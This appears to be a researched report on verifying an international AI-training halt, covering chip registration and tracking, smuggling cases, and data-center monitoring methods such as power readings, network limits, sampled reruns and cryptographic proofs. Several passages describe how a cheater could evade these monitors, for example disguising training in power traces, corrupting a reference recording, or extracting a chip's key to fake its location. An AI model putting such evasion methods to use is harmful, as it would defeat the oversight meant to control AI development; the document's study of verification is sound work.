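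The researcher Tom Davidson criticizes Plan A for slowing AI mainly by restricting new algorithms, which leaves many chips that someone could redirect to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen (2026), one of the plan's authors, discusses this criticism in *Plan A*, a post on what remains to be done, and says that a version limiting computing power instead would be easier to enforce. This counts against Plan A as written for anyone who wants narrow monitoring.

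Martin and Kelly make a more general case in two articles from November 2026. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that independent auditors can verify constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. As with pacing, such an audit would probably reveal more than a chip count does.

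The table compares the four proposals that specify who inspects what.

| | MIRI draft | Companion treaty to the book | 2023 compute-cap draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Training ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed from 10²²; further training of older models capped at 10²³ | Same as the MIRI draft | Ban on development, possession and use above 10²⁴ FLOP; national regulation from 10²¹ | Nearly all existing AI chips confined to licensed data centers |
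| **Inspector** | US and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | A new international agency | National authorities, until the parties negotiate an agency | Auditors from the other country |
| **Right of entry** | Continuous at declared sites; elsewhere within 24 hours if the Council is unanimous | Continuous at declared sites; elsewhere within 24 hours if most of the council agrees | None yet, only a promise to negotiate | Each side may inspect the other's licensed sites |
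| **Duties on private firms** | House clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites; show code and data before monitored runs | Much the same, but 30 days' silence counts as approval | Prove that safeguards are in place above 10²¹ FLOP; report dangerous projects and suspected breaches | Register, accept inspection, secure data centers and get permission to resell chips |
| **Research** | Bans or monitors work that advances AI toward superintelligence or undermines verification | Broader: covers most improvements to frontier methods and all AI approaches other than machine learning | No separate restriction on research | Restricts new algorithms |

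### What the drafts leave to unwritten annexes

Each proposal leaves undecided some of the details that would determine how intrusive it is. The MIRI draft leaves to an annex the exact definition of an AI chip, the list of chip-making equipment covered, the methods for monitoring factories and the approved ways to destroy chips. Another annex would explain how the technical body monitors a training run, which could mean reading a summary of the computation used each day or watching every step of the developer's work. The list of approved techniques, which determines what a laboratory may try, has also not been written.

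The companion treaty leaves the same gaps and also omits the procedure for filling the ten elected seats on its council. Those seats matter because the council can send inspectors into a military base with eight votes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent for leaving such things out. It did not specify inspection procedures, which each country agreed separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI methods also change so fast that a detailed list in the treaty would soon be out of date. But a parliament ratifying the MIRI draft would not know how closely foreign inspectors would watch its country's companies, because the technical body would decide much of that later, subject to American and Chinese vetoes.

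The draft leaves some questions open without even assigning them to an annex. Article X sets a deadline for admitting challenge inspectors but does not specify which rooms they may enter, whether they may copy records or how long they may stay, so a host could admit them on time and show them very little. The draft also does not specify how much evidence makes an accusation "credible", although that is the standard for both requesting an inspection and using force under Article XII.

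The 2023 draft leaves nearly all of its verification to later talks and does not define the "large concentrations" of hardware that governments would have to report. *Plan A* is more detailed, but Larsen lists the design of the American regulator as an open question and says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects. Larsen also calls for more work on equipment that would restrict chips to inference, on AI auditing that protects confidential information, and on lie detectors.

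## How would AI chips be tracked and gathered into declared facilities?

A ban on large training runs would achieve little unless the parties knew where the chips were. The MIRI draft would therefore require governments to find every sizeable group of AI chips and bring it into a declared facility, a process called chip consolidation. Articles V and VI set out the legal duties, and Scher and colleagues describe in an appendix how officials might carry them out.

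In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered both tracking chips and looking for data centers, and put more trust in tracking chips. Advanced AI chips come from only a few factories, where inspectors can count them. Data centers are bigger than chips and harder to move, but a secret one may still be hard to detect. A cheater also may not need a conspicuous one, because developers are learning to train one model across many buildings.

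### Building the register

Consolidation begins with owners, who must report any cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents to the national authorities. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by very fast links, or work together over a network. Scher and colleagues add a matching memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to make it harder to train a model across many small clusters.

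The authorities would then compare these reports with sales records from the past few years. Chip designers such as NVIDIA and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo would have to show who bought their chips or servers. The authorities would probably visit a laboratory that had bought three large AI servers but reported none. Samples of the sales records could be enough for foreign inspectors.

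Within 120 days, each government must give the Coalition Technical Body a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. To move chips in the meantime, it must give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials have supervised its destruction and issued a certificate. Otherwise, an owner could write chips off as broken, repair them and use them in secret.

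The notice rule may be broader than its drafters want. It covers "any planned transfer of AI chips", which, read literally, includes one researcher selling a single chip to another. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say they chose not to require registration of loose chips. They ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to notice when someone is collecting enough of them to build a cluster. The draft's working definition of an AI chip also covers hardware that people can repurpose for AI, which could include gaming chips.

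### Who keeps their chips and who sends them away

For large cloud and AI companies, consolidation would move few chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay in place, under private ownership, once the authorities have added monitoring equipment and tightened security. If they cannot secure the building, the chips must move. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents must move in any case, to keep the number of sites manageable for inspectors. The appendix gives no general rule for sites between those sizes.

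The owner of a relocated cluster still owns the chips and uses them over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. They are probably right about many start-ups, but relocation would be harder on a university hospital that keeps patient records on its own premises, or on engineers who study the hardware itself. A university with three eight-chip servers could not avoid relocation by moving one to another building, because Article V forbids splitting a cluster to get below the limit. Governments might offer owners compensation or cheap electricity to reduce the burden.

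The rule would also cover armed forces and intelligence agencies. Some of their data centers may exceed 16 H100-equivalents even though they do no AI work. The draft would allow less intrusive monitoring there, but the agencies would still have to declare these sites, and the technical body would give their locations to both the US and Chinese governments.

### Why 16 chips

The limit of 16 chips fits the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator trains with 8-bit numbers. These are less precise than 16-bit numbers, but an H100 can process them about twice as fast, at nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They also assume that the chips reach half of that speed in practice, so each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 16 perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7.3 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years.

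These assumptions favor the violator. Using 16-bit numbers and running at 40 percent of peak speed, the same chips would need about 18 days and five years instead.

A lower limit would leave less room for cheating but would be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues expect even clusters of that size to be hard to find, and smaller ones even harder. They still think the parties might have to reduce the limit to eight, which would then apply to anyone with two standard servers.

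The same arithmetic underlies the timetable for registering clusters:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (permission needed above this) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
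| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the registration deadline falls at about the time a training run started on the first day would cross the ban's threshold, or a little before. A cluster of 100,000 chips would cross it in under three hours, so registering it during day 1 could be too late unless officials were already watching the site. Scher and colleagues want governments to be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement starts. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. The commentary on Article V also offers a slower option, which allows ten days for sites with more than 100,000 chips. That would be easier for inspectors, but a site that size could complete more than 80 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

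The timetable treats each cluster as working alone. Ten clusters of 100 chips, if linked efficiently, would cross the ban's training threshold in less than 12 days, long before day 100. The draft counts linked clusters as one, but officials who have not found the clusters cannot know they are linked. The deadlines also depend on the training limits staying where they are. If the parties cut the ban's threshold to a quarter of its current level, as the drafters' estimate of progress would now suggest, 100 chips would cross it in one month instead of four.

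Article V is stricter than the appendix. It gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, while the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 chips. A government that had missed one university laboratory would be in breach on day 121, even if it was following the appendix's schedule. Negotiators could fix this by making owners report within 120 days and giving the police longer to find those who had not. In either case, most of the computing power would be on the register early, because a small number of very large sites hold most AI chips, and the slower work would involve many owners who together hold relatively few.

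### Watching the factories

Consolidation would fail if new chips kept going to undeclared facilities. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. They would monitor the production of its two main components, the processor and the high-bandwidth memory that supplies its data, and then the packaging, testing and assembly into servers. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

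Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used for most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for their memory. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large, fast memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Politics could be the greater obstacle. China is building its own supply chain, and American inspectors would need access to it. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear safeguards, in which Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities even though it does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

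Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another. Selling chipmaking machines would require the Executive Council's unanimous approval, because a country might join, build factories and then withdraw. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to prevent stockpiling.

The rules for trade with non-members are much broader. A party would need the technical body's authorization to sell a non-member any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, even one unrelated to AI, such as a phone processor. Monitoring inside the coalition could be mostly limited to AI chips, but officials would have to control much of the ordinary chip trade across its border.

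### How well governments track chips now

No international register of AI chips exists. The nearest thing to a test is the US export controls meant to keep advanced chips out of China, and many chips have got through. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a tenfold range that reflects how little is known about where the chips went.

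Court cases give more exact figures, but only for schemes that investigators have found. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that the scheme began around October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, while the co-founder denies the charges. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 of them, or fewer if the sum includes the rest of each server. If most of the equipment arrived, this one scheme could account for much of the lower estimate.

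Other cases are smaller but similar. Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on allegations of smuggling another $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes the alleged use of companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and false labels. The Commerce Department has said it will require licenses to ship advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered firms.

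Chips can also change hands more openly. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a CBS News investigation, which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A register that recorded only the first buyer would miss these leases and sales. Article V would cover them because it requires reports of chip locations and transfers, but only if the companies complied.

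Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to consolidation, because the controls are American law and Beijing has no duty to help enforce them. Under the agreement, China would have to find the smuggled chips itself and register them. Their owners might well resist, because the technical body would share the serial numbers with the United States, where prosecutors could use them to trace the sellers. Without some amnesty for past smuggling, many of these chips might stay hidden from both governments.

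### Chips that can prove where they are

American lawmakers hope technology will make smuggling harder. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The options include facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

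In the signal method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, it must have come from less than 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Each reply uses a secret key stored on the chip to show which chip is answering, and Scher and Thiergart consider that key the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could have a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China.

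The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America reports that representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Foster cosponsors the bill, so his account is weaker evidence than a public demonstration would be.

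The Chip Security Act may lead only to periodic inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require some security mechanism, and periodic inspections would qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners who can predict an inspection can move incriminating hardware beforehand. The bill's wording neither rules out nor requires surprise visits.

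The bill's larger gap, for a global cap, is that it covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. China would learn nothing from it about clusters in the United States. Timing signals are also too coarse to enforce a 16-chip limit, because they can show that a chip is in the wrong country but not that 17 chips are in the same room.

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed it (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). It might view a location check differently if chips in the United States had to pass it too.

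### Could a less intrusive scheme work?

Tracking down old chips in universities and offices would disturb more people than any other part of consolidation. A regime could avoid this by monitoring only new chips, since factories make so many that older ones will soon be a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues reply that the share doesn't matter, because 100,000 unregistered H100s could exceed the compute threshold for banned training in under three hours, however many newer chips inspectors were monitoring. They also reject a voluntary register of old chips, because each superpower would assume the other was holding some back.

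Their reply is most convincing for the early years of a halt. Scher and colleagues themselves note that AI chips usually last only a few years. If the chip factories were under control, the hidden stock would gradually wear out, and after perhaps a decade there would be little useful hardware left to find. But if the research restrictions failed and training methods kept improving threefold each year, the remaining chips could become more dangerous even as their number shrank.

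Controls built into the hardware are a more attractive alternative. If an authority could reliably check remotely what a chip was doing, or switch it off, even small clusters could stay with their owners. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation might then be unnecessary, but they do not want to depend on such controls yet, because today's chips are not secure enough against a determined state and owners can decline to install new tracking software. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a system that would resist covert tampering by a capable government, although weaker versions might take only months. Scher and Thiergart see promise in a tamper-resistant processor that engineers would attach to existing chips, and they think one version could take less than two years to design and test.

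Hardware controls could shorten consolidation but could not replace the search, because engineers cannot attach a device to an old chip until someone finds it. The controls might also let small owners keep their chips where they are. For example, a government could register a university's servers, inspect them occasionally on site, and fit the devices when they were ready. Until then, the parties would have to accept a greater risk of cheating.

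A more drastic option is to stop making AI chips altogether. Scher and colleagues treat this as a fallback in case inspectors cannot monitor the factories or stop smuggling. No new chips could then be diverted, but the world would lose the benefits of using them for permitted work, and inspectors would still have to check that the factories had closed or switched to other products. Governments could also dismantle the existing chips and factories. A country that abandoned the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas under the MIRI draft it could immediately use the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues believe that governments can track chips and verify how owners use them, so they do not think the extra time clearly justifies giving up the chips and factories.

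That judgment depends on tracking working far better than export controls have. Doubting that it will is a good reason to prefer a production ban. A ban would probably also require less monitoring, because confirming that a production line is idle is easier than following every chip to its destination, and there would be fewer chips to watch each year as the old ones failed. But it would also hurt everyone who uses AI, because the chips that run existing models would wear out too.

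## What would inspectors need to see inside a declared data center?

Inspectors still have to find out what the chips in declared facilities are computing. Article VII of the MIRI draft would require governments to accept continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. The Coalition Technical Body would choose the methods, which may include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network sensors, controls inside the chips, and declarations that inspectors check by rerunning some of the work. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to turn the chips off, and they would be continually checked to confirm that they stay off.

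The rule is strict because Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. They also want the technical body to see only what it needs for verification, without gaining access to military secrets or users' data. Protecting this information is much easier with some methods than with others. The table starts with the method that reveals the least about the work to inspectors.

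| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays secret | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off and sealed | That nothing is running | All models, code and data | Usable now |
| Power and heat readings | How hard the chips are working, and probably whether they are training a model or running one | Which model it is, and all code and data | Promising laboratory tests |
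| Network limits | That separate groups of chips cannot easily train a model together | Everything the chips compute | Simple equipment, but no full demonstration |
| Declared work, with a sample run again | Which programs and models ran, and whether the declarations are true | The details, if both sides trust the computers that do the checking | Detailed designs |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a particular model gave a particular answer | The model's weights | Working prototype for inference, impractical for frontier training |
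| Inspection of code and data | How the developer makes the model, and from what | Only what the access rules protect | Usable now, if the host agrees |

### Switching off, or watching the power supply

An inspector can confirm that a chip is off without learning anything about its owner's business. Inspectors could disconnect the power, seal the racks and install cameras with existing technology. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the tools that would let them reopen safely are not ready. At 2025 prices, a site with 10,000 H100s would then hold about $300 million worth of idle chips, and users would lose access to the models running there.

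If the chips stay on, their electricity supply gives some evidence of what they are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work. Kimpson measured it with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and needs no access to the software, then fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work (idle time and inference) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the model caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

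It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that frequency per chip, a 10,000-chip data center would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

The monitor's greater weakness is the reference recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted activity, false alarms make the mistake obvious. When the reference included no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. Someone therefore has to establish what the chip is running during the recording, which probably means looking at the code at least once.

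An alternative is to show the monitor examples of disguised training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested this approach with signals from the power supply and found that an unfamiliar disguise caused more trouble than an unfamiliar model. The disguises also cut training speed by between 28.1 and 69.3 percent compared with ordinary training of the same model, so even a cheater who escaped detection would need between about 42 and 98 days to complete a 30-day run.

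Training on several chips is harder to hide because the traffic between them also reveals it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used measurements of chip activity and traffic on servers with eight GPUs. Its classifier caught between 99.6 and 100 percent of training under each of four disguises, after seeing only the other three. Measurements from the chips themselves are useful only if the owner cannot falsify them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that NVIDIA does not claim its built-in security can withstand advanced physical attacks, which a government that has the chips would be well placed to attempt.

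In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought classifying workloads by power consumption would be difficult if a capable state was cheating. The new results are considerably more encouraging, but the researchers designed the disguises as well as the detectors. A state with months to prepare and a copy of the detector to practice on would be a much harder test.

### Limiting what the chips can send one another

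Inspectors can also reduce the need to recognize large training runs by limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, which makes such runs impractical. Suppose several groups each hold a copy of Llama 3.1 and train it together. In the standard method, they share a correction for each of the model's 405 billion parameters after every step, which comes to about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. A 1,000-token answer to a customer takes up a few kilobytes. A link that carried one megabyte per second could deliver about 250,000 tokens of text each second, but it would take more than nine days to deliver the corrections for one step, and a large training run has many thousands of steps.

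Scher and Thiergart find such limits especially promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links between them but a very slow link to the outside. Inspectors would need to check and guard the cables but would not have to see any code. Engineers could probably build the system with minor changes to existing equipment. Article VII would also let the technical body restrict the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision. Limits on precision could help separate AI, which mostly uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, from scientific simulations that need 64-bit numbers.

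Network limits are more effective at enforcing a high cap than a low one. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, an isolated group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three months to complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft's ban begins. Inspectors could therefore rely heavily on network limits if the cap were high. Under a low cap, they would have to divide the chips into much smaller groups, perhaps too small to run the largest models, or look at what each group was doing. Developers are also finding ways to train models with less communication, which would weaken the limits over time.

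Wiping the machines regularly could help with the three-month run by destroying any partly trained model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests this, along with unplugging cables between racks, limiting bandwidth and recomputing a sample of the outputs. Its author spent about a week on the question and knew of no demonstration that met the necessary standard, so it is still unclear whether governments could do this quickly.

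Amodo, an engineering firm, is trying to build equipment for this kind of verification. Its *AI Verification is needed* argues that verification technology would let the United States and China slow automated AI development without "having to naively trust one another." *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make slowing down possible. In an initial test, Amodo reportedly needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack in a way that an inspector could verify, and more than 100 terabytes of storage remained unwiped, enough to hold over 120 copies of Llama 3.1. The test suggests that some of the basic engineering is still unfinished. Keeping large disks outside the racks might solve the storage problem, but would mean redesigning existing data centers.

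### Running a sample of the work again

The operator has to declare which model a chip is running, because power readings and network limits can't show it. The inspector then needs a way to test that declaration without taking the operator's secrets off site.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to check declared work. Devices on the network cables produce commitments, which are short codes that would no longer match the data passing through if anyone altered it later. The operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks a random part of it, and the operator must load that part into a secure computing environment. Computers there compare it with the commitments, repeat the declared work, and release only an answer in a format both sides have approved, which could be as short as "match" or "no match". Neither government has to trust the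 other's digital equipment, because the design relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

Inspectors can check a small sample of the declared jobs. If one percent of the jobs are false, an inspector who checks 500 at random has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one false job. A similar method works for training. The developer saves the unfinished model at intervals, and the inspector chooses two consecutive copies and repeats the training between them to see whether the result matches the second copy. Repeating one percent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take 16 H100s about a week.

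Small rounding differences can make two honest runs of the same model disagree, so a cheater could blame a mismatch on rounding. But with modern inference software, a checker can reproduce the results exactly if they know the hardware, the software versions, the model's weights, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. The operator would have to record the number of requests continually, but this adds only one number for each pass through the model.

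The computers that repeat the work are harder to provide. They have to hold a company's model and perhaps its customers' messages, so the host fears leaks, and the inspector fears that the host has tampered with the machines. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a jointly trusted data center that would check workloads without exposing them to the other side. The report starts from pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some would require major investment in equipment. Scher and Thiergart are less confident about the trusted data center, and call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The facility can be small because it handles only samples, but two rival governments would have to agree on every component and on who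 guards the facility.

Sampling also misses any work the operator doesn't declare, so inspectors need compute accounting too, with power readings or similar evidence to check the declared total. Suppose the operator of 10,000 H100s can account for 90 percent of their time. The missing 10 percent equals the output of 1,000 chips, which by the MIRI draft's arithmetic could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A low cap therefore leaves almost no room for gaps in the records, and inspectors would have to ask about jobs they could ignore under a higher cap.

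### Cryptographic proofs

In privacy-preserving verification, as Lawfare explains, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right code ran on the right data while seeing only the result. A zero-knowledge proof does this with mathematics, so neither side needs a trusted room, but it has required far too much computation for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reports that the best zero-knowledge systems were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

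Anthropic and outside collaborators have since greatly reduced the computation required. Their prototype, FlashProve, proves that a specific language model produced a specific reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then creates a proof for each reply, which the recipient can check without having the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

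Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested, which is too much for a provider to prove every reply. If the provider first committed to all its replies and an inspector then demanded proofs for a random one in 1,000, the proofs would add only 7 to 9 percent to GPU time.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents proofs of inference as a possible part of the toolkit for checking compliance with pacing requirements. These proofs would not be enough on their own, because a valid proof about one reply does not show what other racks are doing. The software also needs further checking. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol sound, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

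Proofs about training are further off. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that rules based on training compute still depend on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training. They add that, according to recent analyses of AI governance, zero-knowledge proofs are promising but impractical for frontier models.

### Physical access instead of new technology

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, so governments that wanted a cap next year could not wait for them. They remain hopeful because greater access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector can enter the building, count the chips and install a camera instead of relying on the chips to report their own location. Software that recognizes training from power readings works better if the operator temporarily lets inspectors see the code, because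 they can then match each reading to work they know is genuine. A short period of close access could also prevent problems like Kimpson's corrupted reference recording.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors could read the training code, partly to look for signs of banned research, examine the data and question the engineers. These audits could begin as soon as both governments agreed to them. They would also reveal more than any other option, because a Chinese auditor who understood an American company's training code well enough to certify it would also understand how to improve a Chinese model.

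Physical access can only partly substitute for better verification tools. Inspectors can't see what a chip is calculating by standing next to it, and a company can show them one program while running another. People on site are most useful for protecting seals, sensors and cables and for making sure that the code they read is the code that runs. The case for relying on access is strongest for simple measures such as shutdowns and network limits. To verify permitted training, inspectors would have to either learn many of the developer's methods or wait for better tools.

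The tamper-resistant processor that Scher and Thiergart favor would sit next to a chip and could do much of the inspector's job. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the chip communicates with. An enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. Article VII goes further by allowing equipment that lets the Executive Council disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance, so the United States and China could together switch off a data center in France.

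### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six verification methods that reinforce one another, because no single method covers everything. The report draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. Under its scheme, verification has to confirm that models and outputs came from the declared process; that declared models, code and data have the required properties; that the operator has accounted for all use of known data centers; and that nobody has large hidden stocks of chips.

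One of the six layers is security features inside the chips, which could keep logs for confidential analysis. Two more are separate devices, namely taps that intercept data passing between chips and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

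The layers have different weaknesses. Features inside the chip could give the clearest view of what it is doing, but a government may not trust a chip designed by a company in a rival country, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing chips, although the strongest taps would require redesigned equipment around them. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret.

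Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but the two that use separate devices are probably less independent than that. Both are likely to need secure computers to analyze what they collect, so a hidden flaw in those computers could defeat both. Baker and colleagues also concede that cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. That work has begun, and in May 2026 over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

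Unlike the MIRI draft, the plan covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the MIRI limit. Baker and colleagues chose this scope partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. To enforce the lower MIRI limit, a government would have to apply similar methods to many more jobs, including some at universities.

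### Inference only, or some training too?

How closely inspectors have to look depends largely on what the agreement allows. Researchers disagree about whether to focus first on tools for a pause that permits only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as showing that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends starting with inference only and adding verified training later, and Lui reports growing interest in that order.

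Inference-only verification has good practical reasons behind it. Inspectors would have a fixed list of models to check against, network limits would rule out much of the forbidden work, and developers would not have to explain new training methods to a rival state. Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into it, but does not want to abandon it or rush into training verification. Lui concedes that training verification is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. If the only tools available were for inference, governments that wanted a cap would have to accept a complete halt to training or expose their developers' code and data. The MIRI draft permits training runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could not operate with inference-only tools.

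Permitting inference makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. In August 2025, they thought models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That view is less reassuring now, because by September 2026 Amodei was citing AI's acceleration of its own development as a reason to slow down. A proof that an approved model wrote a reply does not show whether the reply helped design the model's successor. To check that, a person or an automated filter would have to read what users and engineers asked the model. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough that monitoring is.

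Pacing permits still more, since companies would keep training frontier models. The AI Futures Project proposes audited disclosures of how companies allocate their computing power, so outsiders could see whether a company was moving chips from serving customers to research. The public might see only a few percentages, but to confirm them an auditor would need internal records of which teams used which chips and for what. The auditor would also have to classify ambiguous jobs. For example, a job that answers customers' questions and saves the answers for training could count as either service or research.

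## Could a hidden training cluster be found?

Even close inspection of declared data centers reveals little about undeclared clusters. The chance of finding an undeclared cluster depends mostly on its size. Scher and colleagues think that a government would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place and that intelligence services could probably trace 10,000. They are uncertain about clusters of 1,000 and expect those of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

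An appendix to the MIRI draft rates eleven methods of locating chips in clusters ranging from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each method gets two ratings, because a government searching its own territory has police powers and company records that foreign governments lack.

| Method | For a government searching its own country | For foreign governments checking on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful at every size | Very useful at every size |
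| Chip sales records | Very useful down to 1,000; some help at 100 and 16 | Very useful at every size |
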